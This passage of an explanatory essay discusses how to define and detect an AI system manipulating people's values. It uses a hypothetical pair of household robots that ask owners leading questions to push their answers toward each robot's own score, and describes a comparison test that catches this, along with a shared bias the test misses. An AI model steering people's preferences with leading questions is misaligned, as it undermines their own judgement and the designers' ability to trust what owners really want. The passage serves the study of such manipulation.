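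One reply is that a definition can depend on some facts about people's values without depending on all of them. Most people can recognise a threat or a forged quotation as foul play without a complete theory of what is good for the listener. The unanimous rule is a partial definition of this sort, since it permits influence that every version of the person would accept and leaves the rest undecided. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is less optimistic. It holds that a usable notion has to keep working when a system looks for loopholes and its concepts change as it learns, and it leaves the search for one open.

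*Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes that a learning process is honest if the values people end up with don't depend sensitively on the system's initial goals. Designers could test this with two household robots, one that loses 0.4 points for going around the rug and one that loses 0.4 for taking the quiet route. If both ask the neutral question, half of each robot's owners will answer "quiet". If each asks the question that helps its own score, and the second robot's leading question for "noisy" is as effective as the first's for "quiet", 74% of the first robot's owners will answer "quiet", compared with 26% of the second's. The designers can see from this difference that something is wrong without knowing what any owner really wants.

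The test misses a bias that both robots share. If both were built to ask "You'd like it nice and quiet, wouldn't you?", both would get 74% and pass. Comparing their owners with a group who heard the neutral question would reveal this bias, but only if the designers can defend their choice of neutral question.
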